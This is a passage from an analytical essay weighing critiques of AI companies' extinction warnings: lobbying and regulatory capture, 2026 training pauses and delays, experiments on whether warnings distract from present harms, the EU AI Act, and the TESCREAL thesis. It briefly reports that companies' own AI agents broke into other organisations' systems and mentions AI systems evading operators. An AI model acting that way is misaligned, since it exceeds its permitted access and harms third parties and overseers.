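Executives were also late to join in. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported in July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter asking the American government for a means of slowing AI down if necessary. Amodei's essay came more than six weeks later. Employees often own shares, so they are not disinterested. But a thousand people at four competing companies are unlikely to be carrying out one executive's marketing plan, and the letter fits the recruitment hypothesis much better.

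### What the companies lobbied for

Kayser-Bril's main political evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. The pause letter and the extinction statement followed in the spring of 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement's words and praised voluntary rules in the United States. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

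The sequence does not show what the companies asked for in private. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the Act's high-risk category, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. In this case, a company that publicly warned of catastrophe was trying to avoid regulation by reassuring officials about its product.

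The final Act also imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft did not. O'Sullivan cites these duties, along with President Biden's 2023 executive order, as evidence that speculative risks have captured regulators' attention. Whether or not these measures protected other people, they placed new obligations on the companies that had been warning of such risks. This fits badly with his claim that the guardians' role brings minimal regulation.

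California's Senate Bill 1047 tested the companies more directly. The bill, proposed in 2024 and vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. So Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the most prominent companies that warn of extinction, took different sides, and OpenAI sided with Meta, whose chief executive thought such fears were hysterical.

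AI companies could oppose this bill and still want regulation they can capture, though people sometimes cite their opposition as proof that they do not. The bill would not have covered start-ups, which could not have met its cost threshold, so it would have given the leading companies little protection against them. A company might oppose a rule that burdens only itself and still welcome one that burdens its rivals more.

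Anthropic has backed several rules of its own choosing. In 2025 it endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, a milder successor to the vetoed bill. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) lists transparency laws and chip export controls among the measures that Anthropic and other safety advocates had focused on. Transparency laws make a company publish its safety practices, which adds little work if it already does so. Chip export controls hold back Chinese competitors and so help Anthropic commercially, whatever else they do. Karpf sees a pattern in which Anthropic asks governments to require the testing and auditing it already carries out.

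In October 2026, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Semafor then reported, according to UA.News, that one of the company's senior lobbyists had publicly promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. That matters commercially because a single weak federal law could free a company from fifty stronger state laws. The same question applies to OpenAI, which Reuters had reported in September was calling for mandatory national rules.

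The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the charge of regulatory capture is mistaken. According to UA.News's summary, he argues that real capture happens over years and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are discussing AI regulation in the open and much of the public distrusts the industry. This is a good argument about speeches and essays, but it is less persuasive about a draft bill that the public saw only because somebody leaked it.

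### What the companies did in 2026

Companies can easily make statements, and their lobbying can fit either sincere belief or self-interest, so conduct that costs a company money should be the best evidence of what its leaders believe. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had removed a promise from its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This counts against the hypothesis that its leaders sincerely believe their warnings. Someone who believes that a careless rival would be worse might reasonably make that change, but a company might also make it because the promise had become expensive to keep.

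Anthropic and OpenAI then paused some of their work in the summer and autumn. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* notes that Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for a fortnight, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. These decisions delayed the companies' work and cost them money. But they came after the companies' own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and any company would want to stop and check then, if only to limit lawsuits. By late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released newer versions of Astra and another model.

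The calls for a slower pace in September gave no dates, and TechRadar pointed out that none of the companies supporting Amodei had named a model it would delay. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation reminded him of "a bit of a Trojan horse". PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* quotes Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, on how a slowdown could benefit AI companies financially. She reasons that training costs billions of dollars, most business customers don't use the newest models, and a company preparing to sell shares might do better by selling the models it already has.

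On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court. This is close to what the hypothesis about guardians predicts, since the companies gained a public endorsement of their good intentions and kept their decisions to themselves. The accord does less to shut out rivals, because a voluntary promise doesn't bind companies that refuse to sign. But the companies did not choose these terms alone. Trump had rejected binding rules, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes his administration as encouraging the industry to police itself.

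Chan and Huamani were reporting on a review by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR examined about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Amodei called for a slowdown in the middle of those eleven weeks.

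Anthropic looks inconsistent here, though Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down and had not promised to do so alone. Anthropic had also invited METR in, which an organisation with something to hide would be less likely to do. But "twice as fast" is welcome news to investors, and the report came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledging that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, which made it harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the commercial one supports the critics.

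Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. Eleven days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the first delay with a date attached. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment with human intentions. He says no incident had prompted this. He adds that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay would use up half of a three-month lead. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, more than 100 others were to follow, and smaller research projects would continue.

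The hypothesis about rivals does not predict a delay by one company, because competitors can use the time to catch up. This counts as evidence only if the delay happened, and the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can check neither the original date nor the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, which listed the delay as a business risk. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that the company told investors the delay was a drawback and then presented it to the public as leadership. But the prospectus also supports Anthropic's case. Even Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties. A company that wanted to use the delay to impress investors would also be unlikely to list it as a risk.

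The blog's other objections are harder to answer. Anthropic released new models ten days after the September essay and again ten days before the share sale, so customers noticed no slowdown. The share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches concedes that funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major index, so no one can tell how much of the rise the essay caused.

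### Who would make the rules

Amodei's November essay also proposes five principles for federal law. Companies would assess risks before training a model and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with the same access as employees. The law would limit how fast AI systems could be used to build their successors, at first by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build the next one. It would also hold back the most capable models until they met safety standards.

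The proposal for a regulator with a veto counts against the hypothesis about guardians. In September, Karpf had objected that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. He compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, and predicted that people working at desks in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of its staff's salaries would end up applying for jobs there. Banks also have supervisors on their premises, but the law requires this and backs the supervisors with heavy fines. Amodei's later proposal would give the evaluators some of that legal backing. Karpf's point about salaries and jobs would still apply, and METR's unflattering report is only one case of an outside group resisting such pressure.

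OpenAI's reply, published the same day, fits the hypothesis better. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers would raise as safety methods improved. According to UA.News, they did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

By then, the Democrats were also about to take control of both houses of Congress and had promised to act on AI, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A company that expects regulation has good reason to offer draft rules, whatever it thinks about extinction, and its draft may be milder than the alternative. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that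 is too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

That sentence directly links the warning to the race, which supports the critics. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that the Chinese government had already seen something similar in Amodei's first essay and dismissed it as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". But Trump, who also wants to beat China, considers the warnings overblown and uses the race as a reason to reject them, so he evidently doesn't need them to justify racing. And some people who accept the warnings oppose the race. For example, Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, wants the United States to negotiate a freeze with China. So although Amodei's warnings may help to justify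 a race, other people's warnings are among the main arguments for stopping it.

The next useful evidence could come in January 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with progress on security. If it does so while competitors are releasing better models, and evaluators who have seen the original schedule confirm the delay, the company will have made a sacrifice that is hard to explain as advertising. If training starts on time, outsiders will learn very little, because Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory progress.

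## Do the warnings draw attention away from present harms?

Kayser-Bril also claims that AI executives talked about future danger to make current risks seem smaller. Many critics who suspect no such plan still think warnings about losing control of AI take attention and money away from the present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power. This is another functional complaint, and it is easier to test than a claim about motives because researchers can count laws, grants and survey answers.

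### What would count as distraction

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in a 2023 essay for the magazine Undark that the warnings draw attention away from present harms. He knew many signatories of the May 2023 extinction statement and thought most of them were genuinely worried. But he argued that discussing a hypothetical threat would be far cheaper for companies than repairing biased systems or compensating for lost jobs. He expected action against extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories. He rejected the suggestion that society could deal with both kinds of harm, because in practice "money and attention are finite", and he said the signatories had conceded this by calling extinction a "priority".

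*Nature*'s editorial of the same summer, which Price criticised, compared talk of an AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and said it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. Calo was mainly worried about limited resources, while *Nature* also worried about whose views are heard. In an essay for *Noema*, Blake Richards and three colleagues worried about dangers outside AI, such as climate change and nuclear war. They reasoned that people copy one another's focus, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing.

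To test any of these claims, a researcher has to specify the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parliamentary committee spends 20 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, it spends 50 hours, half of them on extinction. The share of its time spent on present harms has fallen from 100 to 50 per cent, but the amount has risen from 20 hours to 25. The effect of the warnings depends on what the committee would have done without them. If a popular new chatbot would have led it to spend 40 hours on present harms, the warnings reduced that time by 15 hours. If it would have stayed at 20 hours, they added five.

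The researcher also has to say whose attention the warnings might divert and for how long. The public, the press, legislators and funders can react differently. A newspaper might drop a story about biased hiring software for a day, while a foundation might change its priorities for a decade.

### What headlines do to readers

The best evidence concerns the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

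In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate dangers, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked about AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up two things, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

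| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
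| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would probably have passed that test by luck. The adjusted P values correct for this.

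The headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings for immediate risks should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance after the correction. The third experiment did not reproduce this result. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 but compatible with a smaller one. The third experiment also included no Britons, who made up half of the second, so there could still be an effect in Britain.

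The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as mixed. Some readers have also overstated the results. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that reading about existential risk "seems to clearly increase" concern about immediate risks, but after the correction only the first experiment supports that.

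A rating scale also doesn't force participants to choose between risks. They can give both kinds a nine, whereas an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to leave something out. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition, but their main test of distraction uses the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following years of news coverage. And a comparison with a control group that reads nothing can't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about discrimination. Comparing the groups that read each kind of story is a better test of that.

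The most important limit of the experiments is that participants were not deciding what a parliament debates or what a foundation funds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the claim that warnings distract individuals, but leave open how warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes qualifies the finding in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

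### Laws, grants and searches

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses indicators that Grunewald collected in late 2023 as evidence about institutions. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics.

The political indicators are mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most capable models. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on subjects including deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers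 said that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with harms such as bias, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do deal with them.

Funding for critics of present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, but did not say over how many years.

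Grunewald also modelled Google searches from January 2022 onwards. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald accepted was unrealistic.

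These figures make it hard to believe that extinction warnings caused a collapse of interest in present harms in 2023. They can't show whether present harms would have received even more attention without the warnings, because ChatGPT had just made all AI topics more newsworthy. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so some of the 2023 awards may reflect earlier priorities.

Later evidence is patchier. In 2025 Arvind Narayanan, a critic of extinction forecasts, wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes his distinction between the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, and the coalitions that influence policy. He thought the fear of distraction had proved mistaken for coalitions too, because AI safety and AI ethics groups had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's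 order, even though they generally refused to cooperate. His view deserves extra weight because he was giving up an argument that had helped his own side, but it is one observer's judgement.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025–2030, from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8 per cent), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). "Dangerous capabilities" received 21.6 per cent. Extinction evidently did not dominate these experts' concerns, although the question covered only five years, and a single survey can't show whether their priorities had changed.

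The evidence about the press is weaker still. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their claim that alarmist coverage often draws on existential themes, but these stories might add to coverage of present harms rather than replace it. To find out, a researcher would need to count both kinds of story over several years, in newspapers that gave the warnings different amounts of space.

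Concern about present harms could also draw attention away from existential risk. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that campaigns about AI ethics have made the word "safety" so unwelcome to the Trump administration that people worried about extinction struggle to get a hearing. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential warnings don't reduce concern about present harms, but a reader pointed out under the post that this doesn't rule out an effect in the other direction.

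### The missing causal links

Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom are philosophers, tried to put the distraction argument into its strongest form. They assembled it from essays and interviews and did not attribute the whole of it to any one critic. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It helps technology executives to dominate discussions of policy while they argue for self-regulation.
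- It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

Another premise is that if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

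Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this, and they suggest that ChatGPT's success produced both the investment and the fear. More money could also pay for work on both present harms and the risk of extinction. They accept that AI executives have a lot of influence over policy, but point out that tobacco and energy executives had it too while playing down their products' dangers. Wealth is enough to explain this influence, whether or not executives warn of extinction.

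Their evidence on the other two effects is less convincing. They note that Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. This shows that a company will respond to public embarrassment, but it is little evidence of which subjects its lobbyists raise with ministers. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks. But the legislature had spent months on that bill before the veto, and legislators' time is one of the things critics say the warnings use up.

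Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, but the article sets out every step of its argument, so readers can check it. Still, a lack of evidence for distraction doesn't prove that none occurred, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data would help with present harms, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

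### Did talk of extinction change the EU's AI Act?

On 13 September 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in her *State of the Union Address*. Several critics cite the speech as proof that the warnings changed European policy. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), for instance, use it to argue that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already shaping political decisions.

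She then asked the negotiators to adopt the Act as soon as possible, rather than asking for a different law, and said it was already "a blueprint for the whole world". She also proposed an international panel of experts on AI, like the one on climate change, and offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers. Kayser-Bril points to her remark about American voluntary rules, but straight after it she said that European officials would ask companies to commit voluntarily to the Act's principles *before it came into force*, so she was presenting the voluntary promises as an interim step towards binding law.

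The timing also makes it hard to credit the warnings with bringing general-purpose AI into the Act. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* reports that the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, had begun writing rules for it in 2022.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 2022 | Under its French and then its Czech presidency, the Council adds duties for general-purpose AI |
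| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March and May 2023 | The pause letter and the extinction statement appear |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds duties for "foundation models", the large models on which developers build many applications |
| September 2023 | Von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement |
| November 2023 | Germany, France and Italy resist stricter rules for foundation models |
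| 2024 | The Parliament and the Council adopt the Act |

The warnings could still have affected what happened after March 2023. The best sign that they crowded out other matters is a post on an industry blog, the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act Negotiators Shouldn’t Forget Critical Provisions*. Shortly before the final talks, it complained that negotiators had spent recent weeks almost exclusively on foundation models while the rules for deciding which systems counted as high-risk remained unclear. Those rules matter a great deal for present harms, since they cover uses such as software that screens job applicants. The blog had its own reasons to complain, because it also opposed some of the Act's bans, but its description fits what Calo had feared.

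The negotiators weren't necessarily arguing about extinction, though. According to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), the talks stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) interpreted this as an attempt to protect two European developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI. The institute wanted binding rules, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) documented large technology companies lobbying to weaken them. If this dispute took time away from the rules on high-risk systems, the three governments and the companies share responsibility with anyone who had warned of extinction.

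The text of the Act doesn't suggest that concern about extinction displaced other concerns. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes a passage whose examples of "systemic risk" include major accidents, harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. The legal scholar Faroldi thinks the final Act is largely inapplicable to AGI, because its provisions depend on a system having an intended purpose and a general system has none. Loss of control does appear as a concern in the code of practice that accompanies the Act. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" is a flexible and uncertain legal category, which means that regulators could apply it to present harms or existential ones, and how they enforce it may matter more than the wording.

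Research on the wider European debate doesn't put extinction at the centre either. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) studied policy documents and media articles and found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power, education, and the effects of risks at scale. *Searching for Harmonised Rules* (Ruschemeier and Bareis) explains the Act as a reaction to the growing power of non-European platforms.

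In November 2025 the Commission did propose loosening the Act, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* blames hype about AI. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the final version postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is a real loss for people whom such systems may harm in the meantime. But the same law banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which are present harms, and it came more than two years after von der Leyen's speech.

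To show that the extinction warnings caused a loss like this, a researcher would need to identify a protection against present harms that negotiators weakened or neglected, and find out why. Successive drafts, minutes and emails might show officials citing the extinction statement when they moved staff or meetings to another subject. Interviews with negotiators from different institutions could confirm or contradict the documents. The researcher would also have to rule out other explanations, including ChatGPT's popularity, company lobbying and the wish to protect European developers. It would help to compare a legislature that shared the enthusiasm for ChatGPT but paid little attention to the warnings. Without such evidence, the speech shows only that the statement's language had reached the head of the Commission.

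### Setting priorities

If a researcher did find those documents, and they proved that the warnings had delayed protection against discrimination by a year, people who issue warnings would have a good reason to change how they do it. But none of the four premises of the loss-of-control argument would become less likely, because a committee's timetable is not evidence about whether capable AI systems would resist correction.

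Whether a distraction is a mistake depends partly on the chance of losing control of AI. If there is no chance, every hour spent on preventing it is wasted, even if nobody would have spent that hour on discrimination. If the chance is substantial, moving some attention away from present harms might be right, just as a hospital moves nurses to its emergency department after a train crash. Calo recognises this in his essay. Before discussing opportunity costs, he says that the risk is low and that he sees no obvious path from today's models to one that could escape containment. Grunewald came to think that arguing about distraction distracted from the question of how large the risks are.

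If the warnings were proven to draw attention away from present harms, that would also change the calculation behind Price's argument about when a danger is worth acting on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costs €1 million and is certain to prevent a loss of €1 billion. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.1 per cent. If it also takes staff away from work worth €4 million to people whom AI harms today, the full cost is €5 million and the threshold rises to 0.5 per cent. That would rule out some precautions against very unlikely disasters, but someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent would still think this one worth taking.

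Some measures help with both kinds of harm. Price argues that the same institutions will have to govern both, so dividing the work too strictly would be inefficient. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing systems could worsen other existential risks, and Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. An inspector with access to a company's models could look for both discrimination and signs that a system evades its operators. But a method for controlling systems far more capable than people would do little for someone rejected for a job by biased software. If a foundation can afford to fund only one kind of work, its choice should depend partly on how likely it thinks the four premises are.

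## Longtermism and the TESCREAL thesis

A foundation choosing between work on extinction and work on discrimination also has to decide how much future people matter. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, give future people great weight. Some critics believe that people worry about AI because they hold this moral view, rather than because of evidence about machines. The best-known version of this critique is *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the online journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. Gebru founded DAIR, and Torres is a former longtermist.

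Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they drew on the writings of leading figures in the movement, journalists' reports on projects and financial links, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that seven overlapping movements form one bundle, which descends from Anglo-American eugenics and drives the race.

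### Seven movements and three claims

The dates in this table come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper.

| Movement | Central idea | Landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley's essay, 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with free markets leading the way | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
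| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon overtake people and transform history | The word "singularitarian", 1991 |
| Cosmism (modern) | People will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and many who do so conclude that AI matters most | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
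| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Work by Oxford philosophers, late 2010s |

Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold TESCREAL views. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and fund the work. In their account, the TESCREAL bundle includes two visions of AGI, one ending in paradise and the other in doom, and both become reasons for the right people to build it.

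Readers can accept some parts of the thesis and reject others. The historical claim is that the movements descend from eugenics. The influence claim is that their members and money drive the race to build AGI. The moral claim is that their outlook is discriminatory and would mean sacrificing living people for imagined future ones. The paper's engineering argument about testing doesn't depend on any of these claims.

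### The descent from eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. California carried out forced sterilisations from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a model. Huxley is the link between eugenics and AGI. He wrote in his 1957 essay that humanity could "transcend itself", and he became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The Extropy Institute then organised the first modern transhumanists. Globaia lists Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, among the extropians.

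Gebru and Torres call the modern movement a second wave of eugenics. Its supporters hope that genetic engineering will improve people within a single generation, and they say they do not share the earlier eugenicists' prejudices. Gebru and Torres doubt this, and their evidence goes beyond the movement's descent from earlier eugenics. In 1996, members of an extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom, then a student, used a racial slur in an email to the list and claimed that white people were more intelligent than black people. He apologised in 2023, but his critics point out that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Carla Zoe Cremer, a former effective altruist, has described an internal scoring system under which a candidate with an average IQ of 100 would have lost points.

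The obvious objection is that this argument commits the genetic fallacy, since a belief can have shameful origins and still be true. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, links to an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, a field that still relies on the idea of correlation introduced by the eugenicist Galton. Researchers use that idea to measure racial bias in software, and using it does not make them eugenicists. So the emails and the scoring system are better evidence of present attitudes than Huxley's presidency is, though they come from a few individuals in movements with many thousands of members.

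The claim of shared descent from eugenics also fits some of the seven movements better than others. Transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism share founders and mailing lists. Effective altruism began with global poverty and turned to the far future later, so "descent" is a strong word for its relationship with eugenics.

The fear of runaway machines also has an earlier source. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile overview of speculation about AI, notes that the computer scientist John von Neumann considered the idea in the mid-1940s and rejected it. About twenty years later I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described how a machine might improve itself until it far exceeded human intelligence. Extropians may have spread the idea, but Good described it more than twenty years before the Extropy Institute existed.

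### Money and influence

The evidence for influence is stronger, especially for the years when the leading companies were starting up. Globaia collects these sums from the paper.

| When | Who paid | Who received it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2000 | Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute, later MIRI | More than $1.6 million |
| 2015 | Elon Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others | OpenAI | $1 billion in pledges |
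| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder | OpenAI | $30 million |
| First year after its founding in 2021 | Sam Bankman-Fried's companies | Anthropic | $500 million |

The people overlap too. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book that Goertzel co-edited. His co-founder Demis Hassabis secured investment from Thiel after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Companies owned by Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist later imprisoned for fraud, supplied about 71 per cent of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year. These facts make it hard to deny that members of the bundle helped to start three of the leading AGI companies.

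These beliefs may no longer drive the race. Microsoft's reported investment of $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 was more than 300 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant. The money from Bankman-Fried's companies comes to less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic raised from the public in November 2026. Investors on that scale need only expect a profit to buy shares, whether or not they have heard of transhumanism. To defend the influence claim for the present day, Gebru and Torres would have to show that the founders' beliefs still lead the companies to do something that ordinary commercial competition would not.

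Lists of connections can also make a network look tighter than it is. Globaia's list of payments includes $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy to Musk's company xAI, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. The Center published the 22-word extinction statement, so the list presents a payment to people warning about AI as a payment to people building it.

### One label for people who disagree

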